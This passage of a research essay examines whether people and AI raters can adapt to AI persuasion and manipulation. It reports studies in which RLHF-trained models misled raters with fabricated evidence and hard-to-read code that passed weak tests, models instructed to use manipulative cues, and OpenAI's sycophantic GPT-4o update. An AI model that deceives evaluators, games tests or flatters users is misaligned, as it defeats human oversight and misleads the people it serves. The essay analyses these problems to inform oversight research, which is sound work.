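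Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal that was told not to deceive and whose instructions didn't mention the cues. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

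A second AI model checked the responses in the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of those from the other version. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people in these conversations, though both changed beliefs more than the cards did. The manipulative version did better on some measures in the other two subjects, so the cues may help in some settings.

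People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or raised doubts about the person's surroundings. The model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, so this result doesn't show that people have learned to resist those appeals. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by accident.

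The frequency of manipulative cues is still worth measuring because it shows how a model treats people even when the manipulation fails, but it is a poor measure of how persuasive the model is. If the number of factual claims matters more, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, someone trained to notice appeals to fear and guilt could find nothing suspicious in a highly persuasive conversation.

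### Persuasion outside paid experiments

The effects in these studies may be much larger than those of AI persuasion in ordinary life. Participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. Few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. The human persuaders in the study were also strangers, so the AI might not have the same advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

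Large-scale persuasion may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how persuasive it is, as Ben Tappin, one of the researchers on the study, has argued elsewhere. If one person in 100 has a conversation that changes their opinion by 13 points, the average change across the public is 0.13 points. A short video that reaches half the public and changes each viewer's opinion by half a point would produce an average change of 0.25 points.

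However, a persuader may not need to attract people to a new chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and the developers of these chatbots can influence which positions the models argue for. People have less reason to stop paying attention to a chatbot's answers than to banner ads, because they asked for the answers.

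## Human raters of AI output

Developers shape a chatbot's answers partly through people who compare and score them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r, that predicts which one raters will prefer:

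probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If raters favour confident or flattering answers, the reward model scores those answers higher, and training makes the language model produce more of them.

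A rater who learns to see through a trick can affect training only if they then rate more answers and the developer uses those ratings to update the reward model.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest early demonstration that training can make wrong answers harder for people to reject. Participants judged answers that small language models gave before and after RLHF, without being told which version had produced them.

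In the first task, 35 people recruited through the freelance website Upwork had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose one of two options and argued for it. Raters could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so few could have read it all in three minutes. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could test it.

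The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either earlier judgements of similar arguments or general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in a standard set. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

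| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers raters approved | Raters' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

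Raters approved more of the models' answers after the models were trained, although training had barely made the answers more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain this, because raters in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their tests. Some faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but failed the rater's first test.

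Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different abilities and asked raters only whether each answer was right or wrong. They also compared versions of a model rather than raters' early and late judgements, so their results don't show whether raters would have become harder to mislead with practice.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original study's training that made it unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, but argue that the bugs alone put the conclusions in doubt. If they are right, the raters' mistakes may still be real, but the original study is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces answers that mislead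 people.

Later work gives some support to the general worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent, but also made misleading language more common. On a test of political neutrality, for example, weasel words rose by about 10 per cent and empty rhetoric by about 6 per cent. These figures do not show whether evaluators would eventually have marked such answers down.

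*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development, read the model's arguments and chose again. In one format, called consultancy, the model argued for only one claim, which was false half the time. The researchers use this as a stand-in for RLHF, because the judge hears from a single source that may be wrong. Participants were right 51 per cent of the time before reading the arguments and 49 per cent afterwards.

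In the other format, debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite claims, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Guessing alone could have raised it to 50 per cent, so some of that gain required no insight. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to distinguish 57.6 per cent from 50 with confidence. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

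### Do judges improve with practice?

Other debate experiments used the same judges many times. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, many of them student debaters, acted as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. The questions were about short stories the judge had not read. Debaters could quote from the story, and the judge decided when to end the debate and choose an answer.

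These judges got far better feedback than most raters do. They learned the correct answer after every session, and the group met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. The judges gained persuasion knowledge they could apply in their next session, including tactics such as asking a consultant to extend a quotation or to produce evidence against the other answer.

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84 per cent of debates between people and 74 per cent of consultancies with people. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40 per cent of the time, even though many of the judges already had plenty of practice with debates when consultancies began in June. This suggests that skill in judging debates did not fully carry over to consultancy. But the researchers report accuracy for each format as a whole, so their results don't show whether individual judges improved.

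The researchers released their data, and the 413 sessions average about 22 per participant, so someone could plot accuracy against experience. The plot would be hard to interpret because the mix of participants and formats changed over the months.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave 21 human judges no feedback after their initial training, "to reduce learning effects". The judges completed seven batches of questions over five weeks, then a final test. Their accuracy on fixed debate transcripts stayed between 86 and 92 per cent across the batches and the test. These figures do not show whether the judges improved with practice, because the researchers kept changing the models, instructions and questions.

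*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge COVID-19 claims in an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies each. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. These figures compare judgements before and after reading the arguments, not a judge's first and last tasks.

There is some weak evidence that practice helps annotators, who label data for training or testing AI. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), five students made yes-or-no judgements for a benchmark of questions that are difficult for language models. They scored 81.0 per cent on a first trial and 90.2 per cent on a test after training. However, the first figure comes from majority votes on 20 items and the second from individual scores on 100 different items, so the apparent gain could partly reflect easier items.

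*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) followed 25 people as they labelled 1,021 dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence. By the end, the annotators felt significantly more competent and confident. But feeling competent is weak evidence of being right. The readers who were sure they could recognise AI-written articles did little better than chance.

Working with a model can also make annotators more likely to agree with it. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted their own labels strongly towards those suggestions. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Grading models against these labels raised their scores sharply, although the models had not improved.

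No one seems to have published a learning curve for raters facing a model in training. Such a curve would show the same raters' accuracy on equally difficult items from week to week, and developers may have the records to draw one. A good experiment would give only half the raters the correct answers after each batch. Both groups would then judge new answers from the same model and from a version trained further against their own recent ratings.

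### Correcting for length and formatting

Raters often prefer longer answers even when they are no better. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a reward model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website led a language model to write longer, worse answers. Developers and researchers know about this bias and have mostly corrected for it themselves instead of trying to retrain raters.

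Chatbot Arena's visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Wen and colleagues point out that such raters are often untrained and may spend only about a minute on a comparison. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. In simplified form, the adjustment works like this:

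probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + bL)))

Here s is the strength of each model, L is how much longer A's answer is, and b is how strongly length influences voters. The operators estimate all of these from the votes and then rank the models by strength alone. Suppose two models are equally strong, but A's answers are one unit longer and b is 0.4. A will win about 60 per cent of the votes, which would put it about 70 points ahead on the site's chess-style rating scale, but the adjusted ranking would rank the two models equally.

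Voters can keep preferring long answers, because the correction changes only how the analysts interpret their votes. Analysts could also use it to test whether voters learn, since b should shrink if voters become less impressed by length. The operators would need to follow the same people over time to rule out a change in who votes.

The correction can also remove too much. A longer answer sometimes wins because it explains more, and the formula doesn't distinguish useful explanation from padding. Nine of the 16 human judges who answered a survey in Khan and colleagues' study said that longer arguments made debates easier to judge. The researchers used a blunter correction, discarding AI arguments outside a range of about 70 to 150 words, after they found that a language model judge favoured longer arguments.

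A correction for length also leaves other biases uncorrected. Analysts can adjust for a bias only after someone has noticed it and found a way to measure it, and flattery is harder to count than words or headings.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), many users reported that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

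OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' favourable response.

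By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore recognised the problem about three days after the release began and had largely removed the update within about five. By then the update had reached a very large audience, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

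Some people clearly saw through the flattery. But OpenAI's account gives no daily ratings, so it doesn't show whether people who had liked the new version changed their minds or whether other people complained. Flattery could please someone in a single reply and become tiresome after a few days. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

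OpenAI fixed the problem by withdrawing the model rather than waiting for users to rate flattery lower. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users rate the model well. These changes protect users even if they haven't learned to discount flattery.

Chandna and colleagues stress that feedback from paid annotators differs from feedback from users. Annotators usually follow instructions, while a user who clicks thumbs-up may only mean the answer was pleasant to read. The April episode is therefore good evidence about the risks of rewarding users' approval, but weaker evidence about trained raters.

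### What raters lack and what developers have

A rater who approves a wrong answer usually doesn't find out, and any harm falls on someone else, whereas people who buy a useless product after seeing an advertisement lose money and usually realize their mistake. Developers can mix in questions with known answers and tell raters how they did, but only where someone already knows the answer. Raters therefore get the least feedback on the hardest questions, where a model can most easily mislead them. Michael and colleagues note that the immediate feedback they gave their judges may not be available when developers train or use AI debaters.

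Each rater also sees too few answers to notice a pattern. Suppose 1,000 raters judge 100 answers each, and a new trick appears in one answer in 500. The trick will turn up about 200 times, but about four raters in five will never see it, and most of the others will see it only once. By contrast, almost everyone who used the web in the 1990s saw banner advertisements repeatedly.

Raters who do learn may soon leave. Many do the work part-time or for a single project, and even in the seven-month study by Michael and colleagues, people came and went as their other commitments changed. As with fraud, newcomers have to learn what their predecessors knew unless someone writes it down. Raters who stay for years could instead habituate to warnings and instructions.

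Developers can make up for some of this because they keep records. In the example above, an analyst who had some idea of what to look for could find all 200 uses of the trick. Khan and colleagues traced the causes of all 161 wrong judgements in their final test. In consultancy, the most common cause was the judge failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, while in debate it was the honest side choosing its quotations badly. The debate problem calls for better debaters, because training judges could not fully solve it.

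Developers can also combine several people's judgements. In the same study, combining judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. But this helps only if most people are right. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, raters accepted wrong answers about 65 per cent of the time. At that rate, a majority of seven raters judging independently would accept a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time.

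Experts with unlimited time can catch mistakes that hurried raters miss, but having them check every answer costs too much. Experts can also be fooled, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may wrongly conclude that a model has improved. The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but the detector did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

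A developer that discovers a problem can stop training or withdraw the model, whereas someone who sees through an advertisement can't cancel the campaign. But this only helps if the developer acts on what its experts find, and OpenAI released the April update despite some testers' doubts.

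## Can adaptation keep pace with automated search?

Whether people can learn fast enough depends on how quickly new exploits arrive as well as how quickly old ones lose their effect. ChatGPT's users took a few days to complain about the update that made it flatter them, and a model in training can change its answers many times in that period.

The argument that adaptation will protect people depends on four premises: people notice the exploit, what they learn also works against similar exploits, the lesson reaches most of the people at risk before manipulators find a replacement, and the defence doesn't take too much time or money or make people miss too many opportunities. If any of these is false, people may still adapt, but too late or by giving up too much.

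### The case for adaptation

Doctorow argues mostly from experience. The Facebook game FarmVille once got people to water their friends' cows and spend real money, but most players lost interest, and the share price of its maker, Zynga, collapsed in 2012. Doctorow himself spent half a day on the browser game Universal Paperclips before it suddenly lost its appeal.

Doctorow expects political manipulation to fade in the same way. Cambridge Analytica, a company backed by the billionaire Robert Mercer, claimed that its targeted Facebook advertising had delivered the Brexit vote and the 2016 American presidential election. Doctorow doubts this. He thinks that even if it was true, most voters would soon become resistant, leaving too few susceptible people to win an election. He accepts that someone will find new tactics, but is confident that people will find defences against those too.

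The Zynga example also suggests that adaptation can slow the search for new exploits. As players lost interest, Zynga had less money to pay people to look for new weaknesses. This effect is weaker when a program does the searching cheaply.

The 2026 essay *Always Account for Adaptation* applies the argument to AI, arguing that people who warn about AI often imagine new tricks striking a society that doesn't react. In early 2020 its author expected Covid to overwhelm hospitals while Western countries did little. But most societies responded, clumsily and at great cost, and many people now remember the response more than the disease. The author expects much of the harm from AI to come from adapting to it in the same way. For example, if reading unfamiliar websites exposes an AI agent to hidden instructions, its users will restrict it to approved sites.

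The essay also describes how competition could protect people. Suppose anyone can bias language models by posting slanted text online for developers to collect as training data. Companies and political groups would all try it, so developers would have to fix the problem or users would stop trusting the models. If they didn't fix it, a hostile government that tried the same method later would find few people relying on the models.

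The author argues that a convincing argument stops being evidence once an AI can produce one for any claim. Suppose advocates can find a convincing argument for 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. A listener who thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true should raise that to 80 per cent after hearing a convincing argument for it. If an AI can supply such an argument for 99 per cent of true and false claims alike, the listener should stay at 50 per cent.

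Reasoning this way protects a listener from bad arguments but also keeps them from learning from good ones. The author expects people to rely instead on friends, trusted experts and their own experience, as they mostly do already, and accepts that people may stop listening to unknown bystanders who film real events. Telling people that a machine wrote a message has not reliably reduced its effect, which suggests that few people reason this way yet.

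A commenter on the essay doubts that people will notice in the first place. The commenter describes a streamer who played a whole AI-generated quiz and kept praising the writing, while only one other person in the chat seemed to notice or care. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that public knowledge of what AI can do doesn't reach everyone.

The essay concedes that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities develop in secret, in a few hands and very suddenly. Secrecy stops people from noticing the exploit. Concentration removes the rivals who would expose it or give people practice on weaker versions, and suddenness leaves no time for a lesson to spread. In the essay's view, these conditions rarely last, because using a secret capability aggressively tends to reveal it. But human raters may face them on a small scale each time they judge a new model, when nobody has catalogued its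 tricks and no rival is there to point them out.

### Slow customs and harder discoveries

*The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (Graham, 2010) argues that technology now produces addictive things too quickly for us to rely on customs forming in time. Graham writes that cigarettes spread like an infection through a population with no immunity. As people learned of the dangers, customs changed and laws followed, but this took "on the order of 100 years". He thinks that suspecting everything new may become a reasonable strategy.

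He adds that even this would not be enough, because familiar things can also become more addictive. He got addicted to the internet that way, as it changed while he was using it. Someone who watches only for new products could miss an exploit that grows stronger in a familiar one.

People adapted unusually slowly to smoking because nicotine is physically addictive and the worst harm appears decades after the first cigarette, so smokers get little early feedback. Most exploits in advertising have faded much faster. Smoking is a closer comparison for exploits whose harm people don't see for years, as with investment fraud.

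One reply to Graham, from 2019, was that he had considered improving technology but not the growing difficulty of finding new addictions, since people made the easy discoveries, such as turning opium into heroin, long ago. Neither side offers measurements. If the reply is right, the number of new exploits each year could stay level even as the technology for finding them improves.

### How many exploits work at once?

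A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose s new exploits arrive each year and each has a half-life of h years. An exploit then keeps 2^(−a/h) of its original effect at age a. Once arrivals and decay balance, adding up exploits of all ages gives:

live exploits = s × h / 0.69

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The result is measured in full-strength exploits, so two that have each lost half their effect count as one. With a half-life of one year, one new exploit a quarter maintains the equivalent of about 5.8 at full strength, and one a day maintains about 530.

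The table starts with no exploits and shows how many are live after ten years under different assumptions.

| Assumption | One new exploit a quarter | One new exploit a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every exploit fades with a half-life of one year | 5.8 | 530 |
| Earlier lessons stop a quarter of new exploits | 4.3 | 390 |
| Only 200 exploits exist | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| People never notice one exploit in ten | 9.2 | 840 |

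The second row represents cross-protection of a quarter, roughly the share of protection that seemed to carry over in the Bad News experiments (0.10 against 0.37). Earlier lessons would have to stop about 99 per cent of new exploits to reduce daily arrivals to quarterly ones.

Cross-protection would help much more if it accumulated. If each exploit that people learned to resist made every later one 1 per cent less effective, a new exploit would have half its original effect after 69 lessons. That would take about ten weeks if exploits arrived daily and about 17 years if they arrived quarterly, so people would also learn faster when the search was faster. But few people could absorb a new lesson every day, and an optimizer would select the exploits that earlier lessons didn't cover.

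The results change most when the stock of exploits is limited. A search that finds one exploit a day finds all 200 in under seven months. About 166 are live at that point, and the number then halves every year. A search that finds one a quarter takes 50 years to find them all. Each exploit does the same total damage in both cases, so the faster search brings the harm forward without adding to it. In practice, some old exploits would keep working, as they do in fraud, because new people arrive and others forget.

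Exploits that nobody notices never fade, so they accumulate. If new exploits arrive daily, 365 unnoticed ones are at full strength after ten years. Within about 13 years, the unnoticed exploits outweigh those that people are learning to resist, whether new exploits arrive daily or quarterly.

A manipulator who needs only one good exploit at a time can keep switching to the newest. If a new exploit arrives each quarter and each exploit's effect has a half-life of a year, the newest never falls below 84 per cent of its original strength. For each exploit to lose at least half its effect before its replacement arrives, the half-life must be no longer than the gap between arrivals, which is one day if the search finds a new exploit daily.

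### When one success is enough

Exploit decay protects people only against later uses of the same exploit. If a manipulator needs to succeed only once, fast decay protects the target no better than slow decay.

Doctorow's argument about Cambridge Analytica doesn't account for what happens before people adapt. If the company's methods worked in 2016, voters who had become resistant by 2018 would have been safer in the next election, but they could not have taken back their 2016 votes. Similarly, aggressive use of a secret AI capability may reveal it, but by then the first people it was used on will already have acted.

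Human evaluators also make some decisions that are hard to reverse. If an exploit leads them to approve a dangerous AI system and the developer publishes its weights, other people can keep copies even if the evaluators later discover their mistake. Releasing a system in stages, starting with a few users, gives people a chance to learn from a mistake while its effects are still small.

Requiring several approvals helps less than it may seem to, because reviewers can share a weakness. If a trick fools each of five reviewers half the time, independently, it gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time. If whatever fools one reviewer also fools the rest, it gets past all five half the time.

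### Practising on a model of people

An automated search doesn't have to wait for real people to respond. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices. Training on volunteers would have taken too long and required too many responses, so the researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play. They then trained an adversary program against this network, and new volunteers faced only the trained adversary.

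| Task | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing repeatedly between two squares, some of whose turns carried a reward | When each square carried its 25 rewards | 157 people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, where an even split would be 50 |
| Pressing a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | When the rare shapes appeared | 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random |
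| Investing money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | An adversary trained for profit earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

In the first task, the adversary had to give both squares the same number of rewards. It tended to put rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose that square, and on the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one, so people rarely saw the other square's rewards. In the investment game, the experimenters tripled whatever people invested. The profit-seeking adversary repaid people generously in the early rounds to win their trust, then cut repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. The researchers also trained an adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

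These exploits were specific to the way people learn. When the researchers set the adversary trained on human choices against a simple learning algorithm, its success rate in the first task fell to 55 per cent. An adversary trained on that algorithm succeeded only 58 per cent of the time against the simulated people. People who adapted by changing how they made decisions might therefore escape until someone collected new data and retrained both programs. Dezfouli and colleagues propose repeating these steps when the predictions fail. A search that relies on a model of people still needs fresh human data, but a website with many visitors can collect it quickly.

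The tasks were very simple, and the study didn't test whether people would resist the same adversary better the second time they faced it. The results show that a program can find exploits by practising on a simulation, but not how long those exploits would last.

### What headline testing does and does not measure

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger search on real readers. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy ran 32,487 experiments, or about 39 a day, on 150,817 combinations of headline and image. Editors watched the results, stopped a test when they had seen enough, and either published a version or wrote new ones to test.

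Most of the 39 tests a day compared different wordings for one story, so they did not produce 39 new exploits a day. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading on a social network* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from some of the data. In its preliminary results, testing made the headlines in circulation more alike, because it copied features of early winners and neglected the alternatives. The simulated readers all responded in the same way and never grew tired of the headlines. If real testing has the same effect, it refines a known exploit more than it discovers new ones, and it gives readers plenty of practice in recognising that exploit.

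Upworthy's search was also less rigorous than it looked. From June 2013 to January 2014, a system that stored copies of web pages apparently served only one version of a test at a time, so the site did not fully randomise what readers saw. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* dates the site's audience of 80 million to November 2013, during this period, so the flawed experiments evidently did not stop it from growing.

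No study of the archive could measure the same readers tiring of these headlines, because the archive contains totals for each headline and no records of individuals. The closest measurement is the fall in clicks as the site aged, which Robertson and colleagues attribute to lost novelty. Upworthy's editors agree that the style lost its novelty around 2014, and they no longer test several headlines for a story. The archive does include daily counts of new visitors, so researchers could check whether the style worked better on days when more of the audience was new to it.

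Changing results need not mean that readers were tiring. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar headlines and followed their click-through rates from month to month. The typical change was about 15 per cent of the average rate, but this figure counts rises as well as falls. It does suggest that test results go out of date quickly, so an optimizer has to keep testing to keep up with its audience.

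*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) examines headlines that withhold information to make readers curious. Among the earlier experiments it lists, the favourable results date from 2002 and 2014, and the clearly unfavourable ones from 2019 and 2021. Exploit decay could explain this pattern, but the experiments could also have disagreed because they compared different headlines. In 8,977 of Upworthy's tests, all from a period of little more than two years, a more specific headline got more clicks when its rivals were vague and fewer when they were already specific. Readers seem to have preferred a moderate amount of information.

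Headline testing is also moving towards the method that Dezfouli and colleagues used. *LOLA* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses a language model to help with headline tests. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), language models guess which of two Upworthy headlines got more clicks, and one of the models writes descriptions of the kind of reader whose clicks would explain the winners. A publisher with an accurate enough model of its audience could try thousands of headlines on the model before showing any to readers.

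### Why the slower side in effect moves first

When two sides keep responding to each other, their relative speeds determine which strategies make sense. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies how people change their behaviour to get a better result from a program that judges them. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise their credit score. Earlier research usually assumed that the decision-maker sets a rule and the applicants then respond to it.

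Zrnic and colleagues show that the order of play depends on which side updates more often. The faster side has time to find its best response between the slower side's updates. The slower side is therefore in the position of the player who moves first, and should choose whatever will work best after that response.

If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, getting past today's filter is of little use to them. They have to write emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted to them.

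In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never worse. For an evaluator who chooses a rule e against an optimizer that chooses an answer a, with L as the evaluator's loss:

max over a of (min over e of L) ≤ min over e of (max over a of L)

The left side is the evaluator's loss when moving second, and the right side is the loss when moving first.

Suppose an evaluator has time to check only half of a computer program, and an optimizer can hide a flaw in either half. An evaluator who learns the flaw's location before choosing always catches it. If the evaluator always checks the first half, the optimizer hides the flaw in the second. Checking the half where the last flaw turned up also fails, because a faster optimizer has already moved the next one. But an evaluator who picks a half at random after receiving the program catches the flaw half the time,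 even if the optimizer knows the rule.

Human evaluators who revise their guidelines every few months, while a model trains every day, are in effect moving first. They should therefore choose rules that still work after the model has found its best response, instead of chasing each exploit. For example, a bank customer can hang up on a caller who claims to be from their bank and ring the number on their card, which works even if a fraudster expects it. Forgers can defeat a published list of flaws in AI-made faces by discarding every face that has those flaws.

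Robust rules also block honest people and good work, so they are useful only if people can tolerate those losses. A customer who hangs up on anyone claiming to be from their bank will hang up on honest staff too, and an evaluator who rejects every claim they can't check will reject some good answers. Evaluators also can't calculate an optimizer's best response to a rule if that response uses an exploit nobody has discovered. A developer can roughly estimate the response by running an optimizer against a proposed rule before adopting it, but a later optimizer may search better.

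When the game is not zero-sum, both sides can also benefit from one of them moving second. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, applicants alter their records to improve a predicted score. When they can make large changes and the decision-maker updates faster than they do, the predictions are more accurate and the applicants also get better scores. The applicants hold back because they know that heavy manipulation would lead the decision-maker to give those records less weight. A fraudster might have less reason to hold back than these applicants, who want a good score but don't want to harm the decision-maker.

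### When defenders use AI too

AI could make defenders faster than attackers. If software detected and blocked new exploits quickly enough to cut their half-life from a year to a week, one new exploit a day would leave about 10 live instead of 530. But in this model the number of live exploits is proportional to the arrival rate multiplied by the half-life, so if AI also made the search for exploits ten times faster, defenders would have to cut the half-life to a tenth just to keep that number from rising.

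Faster blocking does nothing about exploits that nobody notices. If one new exploit appeared each day, one in ten escaped notice, and the rest had a half-life of a week, about 374 would be live after ten years, 365 of them unnoticed. AI defenders would therefore help most by finding exploits that people have missed, which requires a way to check answers without relying on the judgments the exploit has distorted. Retraining a filter every hour on ratings from people whom an exploit has fooled would only reproduce their mistake faster. Raters seldom learn that they were wrong, so those ratings may go uncorrected.

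*Always Account for Adaptation* suggests that people could also defend themselves by asking their own AI for a second opinion. This could work when the two systems have different weaknesses and one can point to evidence its user can check. But in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who judged debates between two copies of a model did little better than guessing. An assistant can also share the weakness it is supposed to expose, especially if its developer trained it on similar ratings.

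Attackers can target defensive programs too. If they can test messages against a program that developers update only occasionally, they can adapt to it before the next update. Frequent updates and limits on testing would help, but some decisions still depend on people. A bank's software can flag a suspicious payment in under a second, but the customer may need a day to accept that an investment adviser is lying.

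Developers could measure whether AI gives them an advantage. One team would search for new ways to mislead evaluators, and another would run the defences without knowing what the first had found. For each exploit, the developers would record how long it took to discover, how long the defences took to detect and block it, and how long the first team then needed to find a replacement. They would also have to count the exploits that the defences never detected and the honest answers they blocked.
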